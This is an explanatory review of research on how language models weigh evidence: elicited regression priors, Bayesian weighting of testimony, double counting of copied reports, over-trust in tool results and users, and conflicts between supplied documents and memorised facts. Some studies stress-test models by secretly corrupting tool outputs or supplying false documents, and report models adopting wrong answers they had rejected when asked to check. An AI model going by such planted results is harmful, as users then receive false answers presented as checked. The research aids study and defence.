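Zou and Liu then wrote a rule for selecting datasets and used it to draw 18 more problems from public collections. With 20 training rows, Flash-Lite's prior beat the best zero-centred prior on six of them, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On another eight, it ranged from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse. On the other four, it was 8.8% to 57% worse. Two of those four are simulated datasets whose descriptions don't match the process that generated the numbers, so the model's prior was based on wrong information.

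The best zero-centred prior is a demanding standard, because an analyst can't know in advance which one will have the lowest error. Flash-Lite's prior had a lower error on 14 of the 18 problems than the normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which Capstick and colleagues used. Much of AutoElicit's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a weak prior.

### Three safeguards

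Because the model's guesses sometimes hurt, an analyst needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing the truth. Zou and Liu compare three. The first keeps the centre of the model's prior but replaces its stated width with one estimated from the data by empirical Bayes. The second is a hard gate that either accepts the model's prior in full or replaces it with the zero-centred prior of standard deviation 1. The third is a robust mixture that combines a model-centred prior with a vague zero-centred one and uses the data to update their weights.

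The table shows six of the 18 problems, with 20 training rows. The two width columns give the change in error relative to the best zero-centred prior, so negative numbers mean lower error. The two loss columns show how much the error exceeded that of the best of four policies: always using the model's prior, never using it, always using the mixture, or following the gate.

| Problem | Model's own width | Width set by the data | How often the gate accepted | Gate's loss | Mixture's loss |
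|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | −4.7% | −8.5% | 98% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Energy efficiency | −7.4% | −1.5% | 85% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| BNG-pharynx (simulated) | −2.9% | +4.4% | 2.5% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| space_ga (voting data) | +8.8% | +4.7% | 68% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Air quality | +17.5% | +4.3% | 100% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Pollen (simulated) | +57.4% | +1.9% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The gate first estimates the coefficients with the zero-centred prior. It then accepts the model's prior if the model's guesses are closer to those estimates than all zeros are. This works when the guesses are badly wrong and the true coefficients are modest, as with the pollen data. In the air quality problem, two features almost completely determine humidity, the outcome, so the true coefficients are large. All zeros are a total distance of about 1.9 from the true coefficients, while the model's guesses are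 1.05 away, so the gate easily accepts the guesses even though they are still far from the truth.

Zou and Liu blame this lenient comparison with zero, but the model's stated width was also too narrow. A centre closer than zero guarantees a better prior only if the two priors are equally wide, and the gate never checks the width. On the air quality data, the model's prior with its own width had an error 9% higher than the zero-centred prior that the gate would otherwise have used. With the same centre and a width set by the data, the error was 3% lower.

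The gate's largest loss, 13.9%, came on BNG-pharynx, where it made the opposite mistake and rejected a useful prior in nearly every trial. A rule that must either accept or reject a prior suffers the full loss from a wrong choice, whether it accepts a bad prior or rejects a useful one.

The mixture never lost more than 7.5% on any of the external problems, at either 20 or 50 training rows. It weights its components instead of choosing one, and the weights depend on each component's width as well as its centre. On the four main regression benchmarks, its error was almost identical to the error from setting the width from the data, and the external results imply the same for energy efficiency, BNG-pharynx and air quality. Most of its protection on these problems therefore seems to come from correcting the width. This also explains its worst results, on BNG-pharynx and energy efficiency, where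 the model's own width happened to work well and the correction lost part of the gain.

The vague component helps more when the guesses are uninformative. In the test with randomly chosen coefficients, using Claude's prior with its own width raised the log-loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 0.095 compared with the zero-centred prior. Estimating the width from the data reduced this increase to 0.023, and the mixture reduced it to 0.010. The mixture still gave the misleading component about 54% of the weight because the samples were too small to rule it out.

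The mixture can lose to some alternatives by more than 7.5%. On another simulated dataset, BNG-echoMonths, it was the best of the four policies, but its error was about 9% higher than that of the best zero-centred prior. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee reliable intervals. With 20 rows and a width set by the data, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true coefficients contained 33% to 71% of them, depending on the dataset. The plain zero-centred prior's intervals contained 90% to 94%, so it is the safer choice for an analyst who needs to know how uncertain each coefficient is.

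## Weighing a claim by the reliability of its source

The regressions above came with data that could correct a language model's guesses, but much of what a model finds in its context is statements, such as a date in a news article, a figure from a tool or a correction from a user. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) distinguishes verification from testimony and argues that most of what AI systems encounter is testimony. A reader who can follow every step of a proof can verify it without knowing who wrote it. When readers can't check a statement, they have to rely on testimony, and its value depends on how often the source is right and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

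### What a claim is worth

Suppose a source names answer A, while the model favours answer B. Let r be the probability that the source names the true answer, and let v be the probability that it names A in particular when it errs. If A is true, the source names it with probability r. If B is true, the source names A only if it errs and also lands on A, which has probability (1 − r) × v. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, so

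posterior odds of A against B = prior odds × r / ((1 − r) × v)

For example, suppose a source is right 90% of the time. The model gives its own answer a probability of 99% and the source's answer 0.1%, so the prior odds of the source's claim to the model's answer are 1 to 990. If the source's errors spread evenly over nine wrong answers, v is 1/9 and the factor is 0.9/(0.1/9), or 81. The odds become 81 to 990, about 1 to 12, and the model should keep its answer. If the errors spread evenly over 10,000 wrong answers, the factor is 90,000. The odds become about 91 to 1 in favour of the claim, and the model should switch.

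The source is equally reliable in both cases, but a mistaken source with 10,000 possible wrong answers would very rarely give this one. With r at 0.9, the break-even point is 110 wrong answers.

The number of possible values is a poor guide to v when errors cluster. A person's year of birth could be any of thousands, but if 30% of a source's errors come from confusing two people with the same name, v for the other person's year is 0.3. The factor is then only 30, and the odds against the claim are still 33 to 1.

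In his 1820 chapter *On the Probability of Testimonies*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed two problems that differ in how many wrong answers a mistaken witness could give. In one, a witness announces which of n numbered tickets came out of an urn. In the other, the urn holds n − 1 black balls and one white ball, and the witness announces that the white ball came out. If n is 1,000, both events have a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. If the witness is right 90% of the time, the announced ticket is 90% likely to be the right one, because a mistaken witness could name any of 999 wrong tickets. But a witness who mistakes the colour of a black ball can only say "white", so the probability that the white ball came out is 0.9%.

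### Whether models use a stated reliability

On a question with four options, if a source is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly, the chance v that an error lands on a particular wrong option is 1/3. The source's answer then multiplies the odds of the option it names by a factor of 3r/(1 − r). A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, and its factor is one, which leaves the odds unchanged. The answer of a source that is right less often is some evidence against the option it names.

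Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared small reasoning models with this formula. They asked each multiple-choice question hundreds of times with and without a hint, and measured the factor by which the hint raised the odds of the answer it named. Under the formula, that factor should have grown 361-fold when the source's stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%. It grew about 4-fold in Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5-fold in Gemma 4-E2B. Both models moved toward the hint even when the stated accuracy was zero.

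A hint that began "My dog thinks" multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by at least seven on average, and one from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied them by about 1.5. The models did move away from an answer when a professor ruled it out, but they evidently failed to infer that a suggestion from a source with 5% accuracy is also evidence against the suggested answer.

These models have only two or three billion parameters, and larger ones can do better. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), Qwen3-32B moved further from a stated rate after seeing contrary observations if the prompt had called the rate's source unreliable.

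Outside experiments, a prompt seldom states how accurate a source is, so the model has to judge. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If two independent sources make the same claim, their factors multiply. In the example with nine wrong answers, two sources with a factor of 81 each turn odds of 1 to 990 into 6,561 to 990, or about 7 to 1, and the model should switch. If the second source copied the first, it would repeat the claim whether or not the claim was true, so its factor is one. The odds then stay at about 1 to 12, and a model that counted the copy as independent would switch when it should keep its own answer.

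Many sources are only partly independent of each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which the right answer is known exactly. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. Reports from the same source share some of their errors, and the experimenters control how many. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as.

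| Correlation between one source's reports | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The formula used earlier for repeated answers, K/(1 + (K − 1) × ρ), gives 1.9 and 1.4 for the two middle rows, which are close to the exact values.

Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases, but the prompt included the correlation and every other number they needed. In a smaller follow-up where the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the full calculation in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, although no reader could have matched it reliably from a verbal description.

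Shao and colleagues found that a common remedy, telling the model to count each source once, can make its estimates less accurate. When one source's reports were in fact independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, ignored four of the six reports, and missed the correct probability by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). The instruction also made Haiku less accurate in that case, but it helped when the reports were fully dependent.

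Exact copies of a report mislead some models, even though they should be easy to discount. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) showed models false reports about invented people and let them answer "True", "Unsure" or "False". Gemini Pro answered "True" to 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. A note saying the copies were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference for two other models, phi4 and Llama 3.2. Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred claims from institutions to those from individuals and social media, until the less credible source's claim appeared several times.

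Documents from the training data raise the same problem. If a model was trained on a news article, its prior already reflects the article. Finding the article again in a search doesn't provide a second report, so in principle the article's factor should be one, which leaves the model's belief unchanged.

Models don't learn everything in their training data. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models search largely the same public datasets they were trained on. This improved accuracy on a broad knowledge test as much as roughly five times more training computation would have. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that for models of up to three billion parameters, retrieving training documents gave 72% to 92% of the typical benefit of retrieving new ones.

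When a model rereads a document from its training data, it should update only on the evidence that training missed. Suppose an article justifies multiplying the odds of a claim by 81, but training multiplied the model's odds by only 9. The model should multiply its odds by the remaining 9 when it rereads the article. A model can't directly measure how much it absorbed, but the article's date helps. If the article was written after training ended, its evidence isn't already in the prior, unless it repeats older material.

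### How Kawada and Kellis measure the prior weight

The source formula gives the prior odds full weight (a weight of one). In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials to test whether models do this. The trials covered twelve models and eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logical constraints, physics, molecular sequences, quantum systems and genetics.

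Kawada and Kellis first gave a model each problem without supplying an answer and recorded the probabilities it assigned to several candidate answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens. They then put one candidate in the context, as a tool result or in a user's message, and measured the probabilities of that candidate and of the true answer.

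Repeating this with different wrong candidates gives pairs of log odds, before and after the evidence. The prior weight is the slope of the line relating them. For example, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. Suppose a model initially assigns 137 ten times the probability of 138, and a source is equally likely to make either mistake. If the source offers 137 in one trial and 138 in another, the final odds of 137 against 127 in the first trial should be ten times the final odds of 138 against 127 in the second. With a prior weight of 0.4, they would be only 2.5 times as high.

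Kawada and Kellis found prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested on arithmetic, and between 0.13 and 0.69 across 51 combinations of a model and another subject. Such weights can make a model switch when it should have kept its answer. For example, a prior weight of 0.4 turns odds of 1 to 990 into about 1 to 16, and a claim with a factor of 81 then raises them to 5 to 1.

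Two things could justify a weight below one. First, the prior may be overconfident. On most of the arithmetic problems where a model had a favourite wrong answer, it gave that answer a higher probability than the correct one, typically by a factor of 18 or more. A model with such a poor prior might be right to flatten it. Second, the source may tend to make the same mistakes as the model. In that case v is larger for the wrong answers to which the model already gives a high probability, so the correct factor for them is smaller and the measured slope falls below one even for a perfect reasoner.

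Neither defence explains why the prior counts for less against a tool than against a user. When Kawada and Kellis presented a candidate as a tool result, the prior weight was between 0.00 and 0.44. When a user offered the same candidate, it was between 0.30 and 0.85, and higher than with a tool in every model. The model's prior is equally overconfident in both cases. If shared mistakes were the reason, the weight should presumably be lower for users, since people are more likely than calculators to make the same mistakes as a language model. A more reliable source deserves a larger factor, but the prior should still count. In Gemma-4-E4B, the prior had a weight of 0.60 when the candidate came from a user, but no effect when it came from a tool.

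All nine models also accepted a wrong answer more often when it followed "my calculator showed" than when it followed "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. Naming a different tool had little effect. A model cannot confirm from text alone that an answer came from the claimed source.

A model that discounts its prior also discounts earlier messages, because the updated odds after the first message become the prior for the second. On arithmetic, a second message supporting the same answer added less than the first, although a second independent source should add just as much. When messages disagreed, the later one had more influence. Most models correctly gave little weight to an identical repeat, unlike the models that treated copied news reports as confirmation.

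Guo and colleagues got a different result from their small models, whose prior weights were between 0.9 and 1.1. Those models reasoned before they answered, and the estimate covers only options they initially gave a probability between 10% and 90%. Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities at the point where the answer begins, and many of their candidates were far less probable. A model's prior weight may therefore depend on the task and on whether it reasons first, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another.

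### Errors the model was already inclined to make

Kawada and Kellis also sampled 48 unaided answers to each arithmetic problem and found each model's most common mistake. They then offered each model that mistake in some trials and, in others, wrong answers of similar size that it had never given.

All nine models accepted their own mistakes more readily than unfamiliar wrong answers. Gemma-4-31B, the best at rejecting wrong answers, accepted only 6% of the unfamiliar ones but accepted its own mistakes 65% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their own mistakes 99% of the time, compared with 63% to 66% for the others.

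Bayes' rule predicts much of this. An answer that starts with higher odds needs less evidence to be accepted, and with a prior weight of one the effect of the earlier odds would be even stronger. But the rule doesn't explain all of it. In the models where Kawada and Kellis could measure this, the odds of acceptance were still about two to four times higher for the model's own most common mistake than for other answers with the same measured probability.

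Two tools with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage. A model will often reject random numbers from a faulty calculator, but a second language model may well make the same mistake that the first is prone to make. When two models share most of their errors, as those in the regression experiments did, counting their agreement as extra evidence is partly double counting. A test that feeds a model random wrong answers will thus underestimate the risk.

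### How reliable a source has to be

Whether a model should consult a source at all depends on three accuracies. Let G be the model's accuracy on its own, P₊ its accuracy when the source offers the correct answer, and P₋ its accuracy when the source offers a wrong one. If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy after consulting it is r × P₊ + (1 − r) × P₋. This is higher than G when

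r > (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold. The formula assumes that the model treats the source the same way however reliable it really is, and that a correct answer helps more than a wrong one.

Kawada and Kellis measured a model's competence on a problem by the share of its unaided answers that were correct. On problems that were almost impossible for the model, a supplied wrong answer close to the truth raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, probably because it narrowed the search. On easier problems, the same kind of answer lowered accuracy from 76% to 22% in one case and from 100% to 41% in another. The table gives thresholds calculated from these figures, assuming 95% accuracy when the supplied answer is correct.

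| Accuracy alone | Accuracy after a wrong answer | Reliability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 15.6% | Below zero, so even a source that is always slightly wrong helps |
| 76% | 22% | 74% |
| 100% | 41% | Above 100%, so no source helps |

In the experiments, every model's threshold rose from about zero or below on hard problems to at least 95% on easier ones. A source that is right 80% of the time therefore helps the same model on hard problems and hurts it on easier ones. No rule based on the source alone, such as "always trust the calculator", is optimal for any of the nine models.

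Always consulting the source was still better than never consulting it. When the source was 80% reliable and problem difficulty was evenly spread, always consulting it lost at most 9.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the ideal choice on each problem, while never consulting it lost between 18 and 35 points. A designer who can't estimate a model's competence on each problem should therefore usually let the model consult a reliable source.

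Five models had thresholds above 100% on some problems, where even a perfect source would have lowered their accuracy. This can't happen to a reasoner who knows how reliable the source is and weighs its answer correctly, because they can always ignore the source. The loss therefore comes from how the models use the source's answer. A better system would weigh the model's own answer along with the source's. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes one that estimates a probability for each candidate answer, adjusts those that come from the supplied text by a prior the user states, and declines to answer if no candidate passes 50%.

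### The gap between checking and use

A model that can check a claim doesn't need to depend on the source's reliability. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a list of true-or-false variables must satisfy many short conditions. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must match. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions one by one.

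Twelve models were tested on puzzle solutions that broke at least one condition. In one set of trials, the models judged whether each solution was valid and could write out their working. Eleven rejected at least 90% of the bad solutions, and the twelfth, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected 73%. In separate trials, the models had to solve the puzzle and saw the same solutions offered as a user's suggestion or a tool's result. They adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected when asked to check. Qwen3-32B adopted every bad solution, although it had rejected all of them when checking.

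These rejections and adoptions came from separate conversations, so no model contradicted itself within one. The models may not have run the check unless asked. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance, so they needed to write out their working. Most also had few correct answers of their own to offer instead. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles without help. Even so, a user who sees a model confirm a tool's result cannot assume that the model checked it.

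The gap also appeared in science problems, such as those about electrical circuits and DNA sequences. In the 18 combinations of model and problem type where the check was informative, models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of those combinations. Although the models could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, adopting 45% of wrong answers when its working was short and 21% when it was long.

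Sometimes a model encodes relevant information but doesn't use it. For example, an answer to a sum must be wrong if its last digit is wrong. Kawada and Kellis could tell from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B whether an offered answer had the right last digit, with 84% accuracy. But pushing the activity along the direction that encodes this difference barely changed the model's answers. They could read the same information from Gemma-4-E4B with 75% accuracy. Gemma's answers did depend on it, since pushing the activity along that direction raised the model's acceptance of offered answers from 37% to 53%.

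### What this leaves open for the strongest models

All twelve models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They came from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. None was among the strongest commercial models of 2026. Size alone doesn't predict the result, since two 70-billion-parameter Llama models treated tool results quite differently. Measuring the prior weight this way also requires the probabilities of chosen answers, which companies often don't provide. Repeated sampling can estimate them, but it takes a lot of compute with a large model that reasons at length.

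Results for newer models are mixed. The near-perfect scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol show that strong models can combine dependent reports correctly when they know all the numbers. But *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when AI agents should decline to act, reports a cluster of related failures that includes trusting tool results too much. The models it lists for that cluster include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

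*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 on 31 mathematics problems. In some trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 81.5% for Sonnet and to 72.4% for Haiku. These models adopted wrong answers much less often than the open-weight models had on the logic puzzles, but the mathematics problems were easy enough to solve without the tool.

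When the system made both models reconsider before submitting an answer, accuracy returned to 100%. Part of this recovery happened because the program corrupted only one result per trial, so a model that repeated the call got the right value. When a fresh copy of the model was available as an optional reviewer, the models used it in only 7 of 54 trials. In that condition, they were right in all 37 trials where they checked in some way, and in 6 of the 17 where they did not. They may have checked mainly when the error was easy to notice. Still, nearly all the remaining mistakes came from trials without a check, whereas the open-weight models went wrong even on answers they had rejected elsewhere.

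## Supplied documents against memorised facts in language models

The experiments with calculators and users usually supplied only an answer as evidence. A document also contains names, dates and explanation that a model can use to judge the claim. Research on knowledge conflicts has mostly used documents about simple facts, such as who directed a film or which city is a country's capital.

### How the experiments work

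The experimenter first asks a question without a document and records the model's answer. The next step is to write a document that supports a different answer, put it in the context and ask again. The experimenter then counts how often each answer wins. A common score is the *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = memorised answers / (memorised answers + document's answers)

Some papers report the *context-following rate*, which is one minus the memorization ratio. Both scores leave out answers that match neither source. If a model gives its memorised answer 20% of the time, the document's answer 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time, its memorization ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%.

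In most of these experiments every document is false, so the scores can't distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit. A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score if following the document counts as a failure, and so would a model that copied every document if following it counts as a success, as it did in the early work.

### Two opposite results

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues made false documents by swapping names. For example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaration of war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

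Longpre and colleagues mainly used T5, an early language model from Google. They trained it further on one of two sets of questions, then tested it on questions it had answered correctly with the original passage. After the swap, the version trained on general questions rarely gave the new name more than half the time, and returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. The version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more. Longpre and colleagues saw this reliance as a fault, because a system that looks up documents should be able to use them when facts change.

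Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found the opposite with eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models readily adopted an answer that contradicted their own when the only evidence they were given was a paragraph supporting it. The researchers had asked each model for an answer and a paragraph of background, then had ChatGPT write a paragraph supporting a different answer. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer after rereading its own paragraph.

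The results are compatible because the documents differed. When Xie and colleagues also tried name swaps, their models often kept their memorised answers. In one edited passage, London was the capital of the United States and had the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

Bayes' rule partly justifies this difference. A passage that puts the Washington Monument in London looks like a careless edit, so it is poor evidence that the capital has changed. A coherent passage doesn't have this flaw, but coherence is weak evidence of truth when a chatbot can write a fluent false paragraph in seconds. For example, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph that named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and said it had a royal palace.

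*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested the effect of coherence on a larger scale, comparing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens in 31 models. The passage raised the rate of following the false claim in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. But placing unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question also raised the rate from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, though it lowered the rate by more than 25 points in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. Some of the apparent effect of a coherent passage may therefore come from its length.

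When Xie and colleagues supplied two paragraphs, one for the memorised answer and one for a competing answer, the models tended to keep the memorised one. They call this confirmation bias, but Bayes' rule predicts it if the paragraphs are equally strong evidence, because they cancel out and the prior determines the answer. The order of documents often affects the answer, although it shouldn't. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that models favoured earlier documents, whereas Kawada and Kellis found that later messages had more influence.

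### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also included conflicts in which the document was right and the model was wrong. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers by different amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names in three ways, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

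The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer when only one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Document wrong, model right | Document right, model wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 58.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 48.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 37.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 29.5 points |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 26.4 points |
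| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 21.5 points |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed wrong ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A test with only correct documents would not have shown this difference.

The models followed a document less often when its value was further from their own answer. This is the right pattern, because a model whose own answer for a dose is 20 mg should treat 24 mg as much more plausible than 200 mg. But it also means that models are most likely to accept small errors, and a 20% error in a dose can still matter.

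The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their initial answer. For every 10-point rise in that answer's probability, the rate of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points. A shallow slope is partly justified because the models were overconfident. On drug doses, GPT-4o's initial answers had an average probability of 82%, but only 58% of them were right.

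A model can reason well and still follow a wrong document. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more errors than an ordinary search would return, and a model that assumed the usual error rate would have good reason to follow many of the wrong documents.

### Measuring how far a document moves a model

Counting winning answers can hide a large change in belief. A document that lowers the probability of the memorised answer from 99% to 51% doesn't change the winner, but one that lowers it from 51% to 49% does. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore use the probabilities of all possible answers. Their *persuasion score* for a document c and a question q is

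persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log[ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the conflict checks, applied to the model's answers with and without the document. Du and colleagues measure it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and a score of zero means the document changed nothing. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the only alternative 5%. A document that changes these to 10% and 90% scores 2.4 nats. One that raises the model's own answer to 99% scores 0.02.

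The *susceptibility score* describes how easily documents in general can change what a model answers about an entity, such as a person or a place. It averages the persuasion score over the documents the model might see:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

If p(a | q) is the model's answer distribution averaged over those same documents, this equals the mutual information between document and answer, which is how much knowing the document reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer. For example, two equally likely documents might support opposite answers. If the model gives one answer a probability of 90% after the first document and 10% after the second, its susceptibility is 0.37 nats. If the probabilities are 99% and 95%, its susceptibility is less than 0.01 nats.

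Du and colleagues expected models to rely more on memory for entities that appeared often in their training text, and found that the scores were related to familiarity. But neither score measures whether a change was correct. The persuasion score is positive for both true and false documents, and even for a document that moves the model away from what the document claims. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) accounts for direction by measuring how far a document moves the answers toward a chosen target, but a tester still has to know whether the target is true.

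### What tips the balance in newer models

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier results seem to disagree because they mix three situations. In the first, the model sees only a document and a question. In the second, it has already committed to an answer, which then competes with the document. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use.

With one false sentence and no reminder of an earlier answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When each model's own answer stood in an earlier turn of the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. They also depended on how well known the subject was, which the study measured by Wikipedia page views:

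| Model | Least-viewed third of subjects | Most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

It makes sense for a model to resist more on famous subjects if it knows them better. But its own earlier answer is not new evidence about the world, so repeating it shouldn't change the result. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation. However, the later prompt also introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees", which draws attention to the conflict, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

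The three situations are a useful way to sort experiments, but the study only partly tests the theory behind them. It used the same kind of short, assertive sentence throughout, so the claim that a document's quality matters most when it appears alone still depends on earlier work. Some of the false sentences were also absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

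The effect of fame is less consistent in other models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of the 31 models they tested relied more on memory for countries whose names are more common in ordinary text. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because they were trained on enough data to learn rare facts well too.

Larger models also tended to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. This is partly because small models had memorised fewer facts; Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. The trend is not a reliable guide to commercial models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude followed nearly every false sentence that appeared alone.

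Results also differ on post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* that instruction tuning usually made models less likely to follow a false statement. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, which followed such statements 18.1% more often after tuning, so the two studies agree about the Qwen3 family.

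### Wording and hearsay

The phrasing of a question can matter more than any of these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues prompted models for a country's capital with either an ordinary question or an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Switching between the two changed Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Neither phrasing contains evidence about the capital, so at least one of the two shares must be far from what the evidence justified.

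The wording of a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Wastl and colleagues wrote 3,462 false facts in 19 ways each and analysed 16 models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They counted a model as having accepted that London was the capital of France, for example, only if it answered yes when asked whether the capital was London and no when asked separately whether it was Paris.

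Averaged across models, appeals to authority ranked higher than they would in a random ordering of the wordings, while hedged claims and reports of somebody's belief ranked lower. This is reasonable, since a named reference work is usually better evidence than a brother's opinion. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" also ranked high, as did claims in the tone an adult might use with a small child, though neither wording makes a claim more likely to be true. Suppositions ranked high too, but a model asked to suppose something may answer as if it were true without accepting it as fact.

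*Hearsay or Fact?* measured how much less models change their probability estimates when evidence is presented as hearsay. Models gave the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, with and without an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model configurations, "Someone said that" clearly reduced the average shift in the expected direction, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the shift fell from 25.3 points to 19.9.

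A smaller move is appropriate, because an anonymous report is less reliable than something the reader knows. The data don't show how much smaller it should be, because they give only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. But hearsay also made moves in the wrong direction more common, which weaker evidence alone shouldn't do. GPT-6.1 Sol's share of these moves rose from 9.2% to 11.7%.

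### Better judgement or just less deference

A new instruction can make a model follow fewer wrong documents either by helping it recognise them or by making it rely less on all documents. Finding out which happened requires testing the model with both right and wrong documents.

Jeripity Venkata found that instructions had a larger effect than anything else in the study. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When models were told to use their own knowledge, Gemini followed the document 11.8% of the time, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. All of the documents were false, so following them less often isn't evidence of better judgement. A model told to rely on memory would presumably also reject true documents, such as news reports of Maduro's capture.

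In ClashEval, GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt encouraged reasonable judgement than when it demanded strict adherence. With the looser prompt, how often it did so also fell more steeply as its confidence in its initial answer rose. This is encouraging, because the model had the most reason to keep its own answer when it was most confident.

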